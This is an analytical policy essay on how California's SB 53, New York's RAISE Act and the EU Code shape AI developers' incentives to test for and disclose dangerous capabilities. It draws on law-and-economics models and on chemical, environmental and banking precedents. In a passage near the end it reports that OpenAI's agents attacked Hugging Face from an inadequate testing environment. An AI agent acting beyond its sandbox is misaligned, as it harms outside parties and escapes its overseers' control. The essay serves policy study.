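SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave securities law in place. Federal Rule 10b-5 forbids materially false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers shares in private companies as well as those traded on a stock exchange.

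In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated silence similarly, holding that pure silence does not breach the rule's ban on misleading statements but a half-truth can. Suppose the San Francisco company tells investors in April 2027 that it knows of no safety problem that could delay the June release. If it leaves out the March finding and the safeguards it has promised to add, investors could argue that they paid too much for their shares.

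Calling a claim an opinion may not protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a public share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis. "We believe the model is safe" might therefore be misleading if the company didn't mention a study suggesting the model was unsafe.

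Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would also have to prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. An internal finding would help them prove knowledge or recklessness. The loss could be harder to prove if the finding never became public and the shares kept rising.

Both state AI laws exclude a fall in share value from property damage, so investors' losses do not count toward the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. The exclusion does not prevent investors from suing.

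### Claims by people a model has harmed

Someone injured in an attack could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury. A threshold finding is most relevant to reasonable care, because it shows that the developer knew of the danger and could have acted. The plaintiff might also cite the California Legislature's statement, in SB 53's opening findings, that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The statement creates no separate duty, but a court might find it persuasive.

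Causation would often be the hardest thing to prove. If an attacker used the model for two of the forty steps in making a weapon, the developer could blame the attacker and argue that the attack would have happened without the model. New York's statute expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. A finding that the model substantially helped novices with those two steps would weaken the argument that the model made no difference.

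Hiding the finding could also expose a company to punitive damages, which a court awards to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In California a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff generally also has to connect the misconduct to an officer, director or senior manager with real authority over company policy.

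A plaintiff would have a strong argument for punitive damages if the San Francisco company's chief executive read the finding, ordered staff to hide it and released the model without safeguards. The argument would be much weaker if the company disclosed the finding and released the model with safeguards that an outside team had tested, even if an attacker later got past them.

Punitive awards could be far larger than the state penalties. If a company were liable for $300 million in harm from an attack, a punitive award of the same size would be 300 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

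### When candour helps plaintiffs

Publishing a finding also carries legal risk. It gives plaintiffs written proof that the company knew of a dangerous capability, and it may prompt lawsuits from injured people who would otherwise never have connected their injury with the model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies on the argument that the company knew its models were dangerous when it tested them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act bars the use of a published finding as evidence in court.

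A developer that reports a finding confidentially may still have to disclose it in a lawsuit. Both states exempt internal-use summaries from public records requests, so a journalist cannot use such a request to get them from the state. But the exemption does not settle whether a plaintiff can get the company's own copy. Each side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, though a judge may limit who sees them.

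A plaintiff could also demand the March report, so hiding the finding would not remove this evidence. If the company destroyed the report when it expected a lawsuit, a judge could penalise the company or let the jury assume that the report was damaging. By hiding the finding, the company would also lose its best defence, that it told people about the danger and took reasonable steps to reduce it.

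## Do duties tied to findings give developers a reason not to test?

In theory, they do, because a developer that doesn't run a test can avoid both the cost of complying after a finding and the risk of hiding one. Economists have studied the same problem in house sales, consumer products and pollution control. Their papers explain when the incentive is strong and how a law could offset it, but they can't show how AI developers respond.

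### What sellers learn before a sale

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that when disclosure is voluntary, people investigate more than is good for society. A homeowner who may stay silent can use a good survey to raise the price and throw a bad one away, so the survey can be worth paying for even if it helps nobody look after the house. Mandatory disclosure removes that advantage, and Shavell concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they find. Buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, because an oil company that had to tell a farmer about the oil under his land before buying it would have little reason to look.

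Some tests only help a buyer or seller get a better price, so a rule that reduces testing is not always harmful. Threshold tests are more useful, because a developer that knows about a danger can add safeguards.

Shavell's result for sellers holds if buyer and seller know equally little before any investigation and the seller has all the bargaining power. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, keep the assumption about bargaining power but let the seller start with better information. In their example, a homeowner suspects after ten years that there is water under her house. If she hires a surveyor who finds water, she has to tell buyers. If she doesn't hire one, buyers can't distinguish her house from those of owners with no such suspicion, and she gets a better price. She therefore has a reason not to hire one, even though a survey would be especially useful for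 her house because it could lead to a repair.

An AI developer can be in the same position. If its model does worryingly well on a cheap biology benchmark, the developer has more reason to avoid an uplift study just when the public has more reason to want one.

In the basic version of Bar-Gill and Porat's analysis, where only the buyer can make improvements or repairs, mandatory disclosure works better than voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure can do better in some cases where the seller can invest before the sale. An AI developer can make such an investment by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, without telling anyone why.

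However, a right to stay silent would be easy to defeat by asking directly. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that if a seller must truthfully answer "Did you investigate and get bad news?", voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. The European Commission can already ask developers for such information.

### Product risks

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied firms that don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. Each firm makes a different product, customers suffer any harm, and the analysis starts by assuming that firms are not liable for it. Customers who hear nothing can't tell whether a firm found bad news or never looked, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be taken for one that knows nothing.

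In a hypothetical example, a firm's product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It will earn $16 million if customers know it is safe, $4 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they know nobody has tested it. If the firm must disclose what it learns, it earns $10 million on average by testing, which is $1 million more than if it does not test.

Now suppose the firm may stay silent, and that customers' suspicions reduce a silent firm's earnings to $7 million. A firm that tests earns $16 million after a good result and $7 million after a bad one, or $11.5 million on average, while a firm that doesn't test earns $7 million. The test is now worth $4.5 million, so a firm would buy a $3 million test only if it could hide a bad result.

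Polinsky and Shavell proved that firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, but that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Customers hear more good news when disclosure is voluntary, while a mandatory rule ensures that they hear any bad news firms have. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple test for which effect is larger. With dangerous AI capabilities, the public most needs to hear the bad news, which weakens the case for letting developers stay silent.

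The result also depends on the liability rule. It holds under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, because firms in this model take the required care and so never pay. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was careful, so customers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. The two disclosure rules then have the same effect.

The authors add that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require disclosure, since firms could no longer respond to the disclosure requirement by learning less. Real testing rules are less complete. For example, American bicycle makers had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one.

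### Reporting one's own conduct

Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms obey a duty to disclose. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked when someone who has done something harmful will report it. In their basic model, people care only about average costs, and they report if the sanction for reporting is no greater than the sanction for staying silent multiplied by the chance of being caught.

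Suppose a factory has secretly polluted a river. Inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching it, and the fine if they do is $10 million. Staying silent therefore costs the factory $2 million on average, so it will confess if the fine for confessing is $2 million or less. At $2 million, factories have no more reason to pollute than before, because they expect to pay the same amount, and inspectors don't have to investigate those that confess. The discount for confessing must be larger when detection is less likely.

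This solution is harder to apply to AI because a developer's main costs after a finding are safeguards and delay, not fines. A government can discount a fine without making anyone less safe, but waiving a filter that blocks questions about weapons could put people at risk. The government could still reduce avoidable costs, for example by reviewing safeguards quickly so that launches aren't delayed.

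Kaplow and Shavell also assume in their main model that people know what they have done, but they acknowledge that a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer is in a similar position until it tests its model.

### Testing and disclosing as two decisions

A developer first decides whether to test. If the test leads to a threshold finding, it then decides whether to disclose the finding and comply with its duties, or conceal it. A simple calculation of these choices needs six quantities:

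- *C*, the cost of complying after a finding, including lost revenue from a delay;
- *D*, the chance that the authorities detect concealment;
- *S*, the sanction for concealment;
- *T*, the cost of the test;
- *F*, the chance that the test leads to a finding;
- *V*, what the developer gains from knowing what its model can do, apart from any legal duty.

In the second decision, a developer that cares only about average costs will conceal a finding if *C* is greater than *D* × *S*. This comparison leaves out liability for harm.

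If complying costs $200 million, a $1 million fine can't deter concealment even if detection is certain. A $600 million fine deters it if the chance of detection is above one in three. If a company that is caught must also pay the $200 million to comply, the chance only has to be above one in four.

In the earlier example of the San Francisco company, the maximum fines in California, New York and the EU totaled $130 million. If complying cost the company $200 million, the fines alone would not deter concealment. But if it had already built the safeguards and complying cost only $20 million, a one-in-six chance of paying $130 million would be enough. Lowering the cost of compliance can therefore encourage disclosure as much as raising the fine.

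The developer decides whether to test knowing that, after a finding, it will comply or conceal, whichever is cheaper. It will therefore test only if *V* is greater than *T* + *F* × (the smaller of *C* and *D* × *S*).

Suppose a test costs $5 million, has a 40 per cent chance of producing a finding, and gives the company knowledge worth $50 million. Complying still costs $200 million, and the chance of detecting concealment is 50 per cent. The table shows what happens as the sanction rises.

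| Sanction for concealment | Cheaper choice after a finding | Average total cost of testing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Conceal, for $0.5 million | $5.2 million | Tests and hides any finding |
| $200 million | Conceal, for $100 million | $45 million | Tests and hides any finding |
| $300 million | Conceal, for $150 million | $65 million | Does not test |
| $600 million | Comply, for $200 million | $85 million | Does not test |

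The company stops testing once the sanction for concealment passes $225 million, well below the $400 million at which it would choose to disclose a finding. No sanction for concealment can therefore make this company both test and disclose. To get both, a government also has to penalize the company for not testing.

Suppose the law also requires the test, and a company that skips it has a one-in-two chance of a $100 million fine. Skipping the test now costs $50 million on average. Testing and complying costs $85 million and gives the company knowledge worth $50 million, a net loss of $35 million. The company tests because it loses less that way, and it then discloses what it finds because of the $600 million sanction for concealment.

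A company might still meet the testing duty with a weak test. Suppose it can spend $1 million on a test with so little elicitation that the test has only a 5 per cent chance of producing a finding. The company would pay $11 million on average, including compliance, and might learn something worth $15 million. If the weak test satisfies the law, the company gains $4 million on average and has no reason to run a thorough one. If inspectors treat a weak test as no test, with the same one-in-two chance of a $100 million fine, the company loses $46 million on average and the thorough test is again the cheapest option.

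The state laws are most exposed to this problem because they require only the tests a developer has promised to run. The EU Code sets standards for elicitation, but these change developers' incentives only if the AI Office checks compliance.

### When penalties make silence more attractive

Damages paid to buyers can reduce disclosure in another way. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) considers a seller who sometimes learns what an asset is worth and must compensate the buyer if an investigation shows that he withheld the information. Over a wide range of conditions, the seller discloses *less* often as the damages increase. In the published version, Dye reports the same effect as the chance of getting caught rises.

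This happens because buyers expect some compensation if the seller has hidden bad news, so they will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. The result holds as long as the average damages a seller would pay, given the chance of escaping detection, are less than the amount the buyer overpaid. Above that, a seller with bad news does better by disclosing it.

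Dye's result could apply to an AI company that sells shares to investors who could sue it later. It doesn't apply directly to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the states collect the penalties and customers don't receive them as compensation.

### Charging more for ignorance

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies firms that must investigate before they can find and fix pollution. An investigation creates documents and witnesses, so the government is more likely to catch a firm that investigates but leaves the problem unfixed. The brewer Coors discovered during its own review that spilled beer was causing illegal emissions and told Colorado's regulator, which would never have known about them without the review. Coors then faced a demand for more than $1 million in fines.

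An ordinary fine can fail because it gives a firm a reason not to investigate. In one example, a firm's pollution does $30 million of harm and would cost $20 million to fix. The government has a 30 per cent chance of detecting it if the firm has investigated and a 15 per cent chance if it hasn't. With a fine of $100 million, a firm that knows about the pollution faces an average fine of $30 million and will pay to fix it. A firm that stays ignorant faces an average fine of only $15 million. It won't investigate even if the investigation is free, because finding the pollution would lead it to spend $20 million on the repair.

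Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining a firm more if it hasn't investigated. In this example, the ignorant firm would be fined $200 million. Both firms would then face an average fine of $30 million for unfixed pollution, and the ignorant firm would gain by investigating if that cost less than $10 million.

The government usually can't observe how hard a firm has investigated, so the authors propose three indirect signs:

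- **How the government discovered the problem.** If it found a revealing internal document, the firm probably investigated and should pay less. If it found the problem without one, the firm should pay more.
- **Whether the firm reported it.** A firm can't give a verifiable account of a problem it never looked for, so a discount for reporting also rewards investigation.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed it.** If the problem was cheap enough that an informed firm would have fixed it, the firm probably never looked, and should pay an extra fine. The authors call this *inverse negligence*.

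For the first method, they assume that 70 per cent of the investigating firms that are caught leave a revealing document, compared with 20 per cent of those that didn't investigate. They give the fine as one-third of the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, but their calculations work only if the lower fine is one and a third times the harm. For $30 million of harm, the fines would then be $40 million and $240 million, and both kinds of firm would expect to pay $30 million after allowing for their chances of being caught.

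Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that, under the second method, a firm might report its minor problems to distract attention from a serious one. An AI developer could, for example, report a finding about hacking while avoiding tests for biological weapons.

Inverse negligence reverses the usual approach of punishing a company more severely if it knew about a danger and did nothing. Applied to AI, it would add a penalty if outside testers easily found a dangerous capability that the developer had never looked for and could have guarded against cheaply. Regulators would need to estimate what the safeguards would have cost, which is difficult for a new kind of model.

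All these solutions assume that the government can set fines as high as it needs to. If a catastrophe did $1 billion of damage and the chance of catching the company was 30 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion, more than 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Reasons to test despite the duties

Liability for harm can make testing worthwhile even if the law doesn't require it. In the two-step example, suppose an attack using the model would cost the company $2 billion in damages. If the model has crossed the threshold, the chance of such an attack is 5 per cent without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. Testing and complying then reduces the company's average liability from $40 million to $4 million. Adding this $36 million saving to the $50 million the company gains from knowing what the model can do makes testing worth $86 million. Testing costs $85 million,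 so the company would choose to test, but by a margin of only $1 million.

Liability also makes concealment less attractive. Once the company has a finding, safeguards reduce its average liability by $90 million, so the chance of detection needed for a $600 million fine to deter concealment falls from about 33 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Strict liability gives a company the strongest reason to test, because the company pays for harm whether or not it knew of the danger. Under negligence, a company that didn't test may escape liability if a court thinks it had no reason to. The negligence rule in Polinsky and Shavell's paper concerns care in making the product. If courts also treated a failure to test as careless, negligence would encourage testing more than it does in their calculations. Under either rule, causation may be hard to prove, and a company can't pay more than it has.

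A developer has its own reasons to test, because it needs to know its model well enough to sell it and use it safely. Tests of hacking ability help with both, because they also show how secure the company's own testing environment needs to be. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because its testing environment was inadequate. Biological weapons tests have less commercial value, so duties tied to findings are more likely to discourage them.

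Customers may infer a bad result when a company says nothing. Polinsky and Shavell contrast their results with an earlier theory in which every firm is known to have tested its product. In that theory, the firm with the best result discloses it to stand out, then the next best does the same, until every firm has disclosed. Companies can stay silent in Polinsky and Shavell's model because some of them have no result to disclose. If AI developers had to publish which tests they had run, even without the scores, a missing result would look much more suspicious.

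Staffing and reputation also give developers reasons to test. Safety researchers may leave a company that won't let them test properly, and they are hard to replace. A company that wants governments or large businesses to trust it would also lose more from an avoidable disaster than from missing one launch date.

### Where the assumptions fit AI poorly

In Polinsky and Shavell's theory, customers avoid dangerous products because they would suffer the harm themselves. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the AI company's customers. Customers may therefore keep buying an AI model after it is found to be dangerous, so lost sales are a weaker reason to avoid testing than the theory suggests. The cost of safeguards and delay is probably a stronger reason, and Anthropic reportedly cited that incentive not to test when it rewrote its safety policy.

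The theory also leaves out partial knowledge, because it treats testing as a choice between knowing and not knowing. AI developers learn about a model gradually, from benchmarks, staff who use it and customer complaints, so it is hard for them to stay completely ignorant. A company can more easily suspect a problem and not investigate it, as in the example of the house with water underneath.

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that one firm's test reveals nothing about another firm's product. With AI, if one laboratory finds that its model helps novices with biology, a rival with a similar model has reason to suspect the same of its own. One company's finding can therefore make it harder for others to claim they had no reason to test. But a company may also wait for a competitor to test first and bear the cost.

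A delay can cost far more than $200 million if a rival takes the market, and nobody knows how likely detection is under laws this new. A company also may not weigh these costs as a single careful decision-maker would. A product head may think mainly about the next launch, and a scientist may run the biology test before anyone in management has considered what a finding would cost.

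## What happened in other industries where a firm's own findings triggered duties?

Chemical makers, polluting factories and banks have worked for decades under rules that attach duties or costs to what a firm learns about its own risks. Their experience helps show whether such rules discourage testing. A firm might respond by testing less, reporting less of what it finds, or measuring in a way that understates its risks. Researchers can often detect the last two by comparing a firm's reports with its files or with later events. Reduced testing is much harder to detect because a study that nobody ran leaves no results to compare.

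### Chemicals: the duty to report a substantial risk

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, in effect since January 1977, requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former EPA managers, explains that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, including those of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

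The duty to report begins before a company has reached a firm conclusion about risk. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reportable information usually doesn't prove a risk exists. For example, EPA told companies to consider reporting a significant rise in tumours in an animal study at once, without first weighing it against other evidence.

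Section 8(e) does not require a company to search for information, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. A company that never tests a chemical may therefore have nothing to report, and SB 53 leaves a similar gap.

By 1991 EPA had found that some companies were "wrongly discounting" serious results by doing further assessments of their own. Some companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing and reporting old studies. EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered companies a one-time deal.

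### The 1991 audit programme

Under the deal, a company searched its files and paid a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other late study. EPA capped the total at $1 million per company. If a company decided that a study was not reportable and withheld it, EPA could still seek the ordinary penalty.

At $6,000 per study, a company reached the cap with its 167th study and could submit any others at no further charge. Even below the cap, companies had reason to submit doubtful studies, because the ordinary penalty could be far higher. In a later settlement with Hewlett-Packard, EPA limited the company's liability for an audit to $600,000. The audit produced nine section 8(e) reports, and EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* estimates that each would have led to a million-dollar case without the limit.

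EPA originally wanted all the studies by October 1991, but it moved the deadline to February 1992 and offered extensions to companies with many records to review (EPA 1991). EPA reported that 123 companies took part and sent in about 10,500 submissions, or roughly 85 each. Outside the programme, EPA received about 5,600 initial notices between 1977 and June 2005, or 195 a year, so the programme brought in about as many as EPA would ordinarily receive in 54 years.

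This is strong evidence of under-reporting, since the companies already had the information. It doesn't mean that they hid 10,500 serious dangers, because the low fixed penalties encouraged them to send in doubtful studies. A notice also does not necessarily lead EPA to regulate a chemical.

The programme also can't show whether section 8(e) discouraged companies from running new studies. EPA now expects about 552 notices a year from only 35 companies. It says nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because larger ones can afford toxicity tests. The number of notices therefore depends partly on which companies can afford testing.

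Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but they did not have to include test data. EPA partly made up for the missing tests by learning to predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure, as Auer and colleagues describe. By 2016 EPA had received more than 50,000 notices of new chemicals, and had regulated or required testing for over 30 per cent of those chemicals.

### PFOS and PFOA

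Section 8(e) worked well for one chemical and badly for a related one. In the late 1990s, substantial-risk notices drew EPA's attention to PFOS, an ingredient in stain repellents. New studies showed that it had serious effects in animals and was present in people and wildlife around the world. Auer and colleagues report that the American manufacturer voluntarily stopped making it after talks with EPA, which then strictly limited the use of some 270 related chemicals. The notices led to action, though this doesn't prove that the manufacturer had reported promptly.

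DuPont, which used PFOA to make Teflon, agreed in December 2005 to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, and DuPont did not admit liability (Los Angeles Times, *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*). Seven of the eight concerned failures to report data on PFOA (HealthDay, *EPA Fines DuPont $16.5M for Teflon Cover-Up*, 2005).

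EPA said that DuPont had information about PFOA's risks as early as 1981, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). A company spokesperson said DuPont had interpreted the reporting requirements differently. If EPA was right, this was another case of under-reporting, and the audit programme had ended nine years earlier without uncovering the information.

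A private lawsuit did more to expose DuPont. In *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare*, Nathaniel Rich (2016) describes how Rob Bilott, a lawyer for a West Virginia farmer, obtained the company's internal documents and sent evidence from them to regulators in 2001. Rich puts the settlement at less than 2 per cent of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year. Leaving aside the private lawsuits, if reporting would have cost DuPont even 2 per cent of one year's PFOA profits, the company would have saved money by staying silent and paying the settlement.

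### Environmental self-audits

Since 1995, the EPA has reduced fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations of environmental law. One part of each fine takes back the money the company saved by breaking the law, and the other, the *gravity* component, punishes the company.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) studied a version of the policy under which EPA waived the whole gravity component of the penalty if a company discovered the violation through systematic auditing. The company had to report the violation within 21 days, correct it within 60 and take steps to prevent another. If the company discovered the violation in some other way, EPA waived 75 per cent of the gravity component.

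EPA called use of the policy "widespread" because about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations by October 1999. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined how serious the violations were by comparing 137 cases under the policy, containing about 3,400 violations, with EPA's ordinary enforcement cases from 1994 to 1999.

| | Disclosed under the audit policy | EPA's ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
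| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases; $527,236 in court cases |

In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations. In 511 of them, it had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

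Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the discount may explain the pattern. If a company cares only about average costs, it will report when the gravity component's share of the fine is greater than its chance of escaping detection. The gravity component made up 98 per cent of GTE's fine, so reporting would have paid even if EPA had only a 3 per cent chance of catching it. If a factory's savings from not replacing its pollution filters made up half of its fine, it would gain by reporting only if its chance of being caught were above 50 per cent.

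The difference may have other explanations. A company may spend less to find missing paperwork than to find a leak, and it may face private lawsuits if it admits to illegal emissions. The policy itself also explains some of the difference, because EPA excluded violations that caused actual harm.

The study shows that companies disclosed mostly minor violations, but it can't show whether they had looked for serious ones. A company might have found an illegal emission and not reported it, whether or not it fixed the problem. Pfaff and Sanchirico think it possible, "perhaps likely", that many audits were never reported to EPA.

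A later study, *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others that had been caught. It found that companies were more likely to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting requirements than emissions or permit violations. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, which casts some doubt on the theory that a greater chance of detection leads to more disclosure.

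The size of the discount seems to have mattered to some companies. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* describes EPA's only formal evaluation of the policy as a voluntary survey of a small number of users in 1999. In EPA's *Audit User's Survey Results Part I*, one company replied that there was a "good chance we would not be caught" if it did not report, and that reporting might have been too expensive without a certain reduction in the fine.

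EPA also had some success with a campaign on nitrates, in which nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities. They paid just over $1.4 million in total, or about $2,400 each. According to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*, the share of nitrate releases and waste reported rose from 60 to 98 per cent, and the audits uncovered 420 million pounds of nitrates that companies had left out of earlier reports.

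Even minor disclosures can be a sign that a firm will improve. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that voluntarily reported violations to the EPA and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, even though regulators had turned their attention elsewhere.

The improvement in environmental performance is the more persuasive result, since inspectors will find fewer violations at places they visit less often. However, the facilities had chosen to report, so their managers may already have been trying to improve. Toffel and Short's results suggest that self-reporting can help a regulator identify better-run firms, but they don't show that forcing a reluctant firm to report would improve how it is run.

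### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, known as equity capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier assets require more capital. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, many large banks have been able to calculate these requirements with their own risk models. A higher risk estimate requires more capital, which gives the bank a reason to keep the estimate low. But the bank has to produce an estimate, so unlike a chemical company, it can't avoid the duty by not assessing the risk.

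A bank calculated the *value at risk* for its trading business, which is the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. In a year of 250 trading days, a bank with an accurate model should have two or three larger losses, which regulators call exceptions. The bank's basic capital requirement was three times its average value at risk. This multiplier rose to 3.4 if the bank had five exceptions in a year, and to four if it had ten.

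Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million at first. Assuming its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about eight exceptions in a year. The multiplier for eight exceptions is 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $300 million. The penalty cancels the saving, but only after the exceptions have built up, and a bank that is short of capital may consider the delay worthwhile.

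Consistent with this incentive, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. Under-reporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress, and among banks with larger trading businesses.

One innocent explanation is that turbulent markets both reduce a bank's capital and cause losses that a model built in good faith would miss. To separate this from deliberate understatement, the researchers looked at a point where the Basel penalties jump, which suddenly changes the benefit of understating risk. The results supported their view that banks understated risk to save capital.

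*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied loans from German banks, which began using their own models to set capital requirements for loans in 2007. The banks introduced the models in stages, so the study could compare loans covered by the models with loans still under the older, simpler rules.

In a version of the study that the European Central Bank published in 2016, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rate. If a bank expected 200 out of 10,000 loans to default, for example, 250 to 300 would actually default. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than the other loans, even though banks had to hold less capital against them.

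The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier and that the low estimates were not honest mistakes. Banks that had more to gain from understating the risk also understated it more. Both bank studies therefore point to biased measurement. Researchers could detect the bias because the records were detailed enough to compare each estimate with actual losses.

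### How well do these cases fit AI?

The table compares the chemical and banking rules with the rules for AI developers.

| | Who defines what triggers the duty? | Must the firm look? | What could reveal an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, section 8(e) | Congress and EPA | No | The firm's files and later studies |
| Banks | Regulators set the standard; the bank builds the model | Yes | Trading losses and loan defaults |
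| AI in California and New York | The developer | Only as its framework promises | Leaks, incidents and outside tests |
| AI under the EU Code | The developer, within limits set by the Code | Yes | The same, plus evidence given to the AI Office |

The state laws are closer to section 8(e), since a developer may be able to avoid a finding by not testing. The EU Code is closer to the banking rules, and the bank studies suggest that signatories who can't avoid the tests may bias the results instead.

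AI developers also have more freedom than either chemical companies or banks because they control both the test and the threshold, so the older cases probably understate the problem on this point. DuPont could argue about what "substantial risk" meant, but it could not rewrite the law. Even if a bank built a model that understated its risk, it could not relax the standard so that losses could exceed the model's estimate on one day in 20 instead of one in 100.

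However, a bank has a more constant incentive to understate risk than an AI developer does. Almost any reduction in a bank's risk estimate lowers the capital it must hold, whereas a developer gains little from lowering a score that is already far below its threshold. If developers do understate their results, the bias should be greatest for models close to a threshold, so outside testers with limited time could test those models first.

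The biggest difference is that AI developers lack a record of losses. A regulator can usually see within a year or two that a bank has eight exceptions when it should have two or three. Suppose an AI developer estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and the true figure is 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent if the developer was right and about 90 per cent if it was wrong, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from those ten years about which figure was correct.

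Less serious events can provide some evidence, as the attack on Hugging Face did about OpenAI's models and its testing environment. Such evidence is harder to get for biological risks, because a model can have a dangerous ability for years before anyone misuses it. Test results can also be disputed. EPA found that companies could dispute even a tumour count, and AI developers don't yet agree on how to measure much of what they are looking for.

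AI regulators could borrow one idea from the German loan study, which compared the risk estimates that banks gave regulators with the interest rates the banks charged customers. A developer may want its model to look weak in a biology assessment and strong in a sales presentation. If the developer told drug companies that the model could replace an experienced laboratory scientist, a regulator could ask how that fits with its conclusion that the model fell below the threshold for dangerous capability. The two claims might concern different tasks, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a false report.

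There are also too few AI developers for studies like these. Pfaff and Sanchirico had thousands of violations to compare, but only a handful of AI companies have published threshold findings. Each defines its thresholds differently. Researchers could not easily separate the effect of a law from the effect of a new chief executive or a rival's new model. But a small industry is easier to supervise closely. EPA had to persuade 123 chemical companies to search their own files, while an AI regulator with enough expert staff and legal access could examine every major developer's tests itself.

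The self-audit studies don't fit the AI record perfectly either. Companies using the EPA's policy disclosed mostly minor violations, whereas OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest level of hacking ability, a finding it had other reasons to publish.

Silence can also do more harm in AI. If a factory quietly repairs a leak, its neighbours get most of the benefit, but an AI developer that quietly adds a biology filter gives no warning to rivals with similar models.
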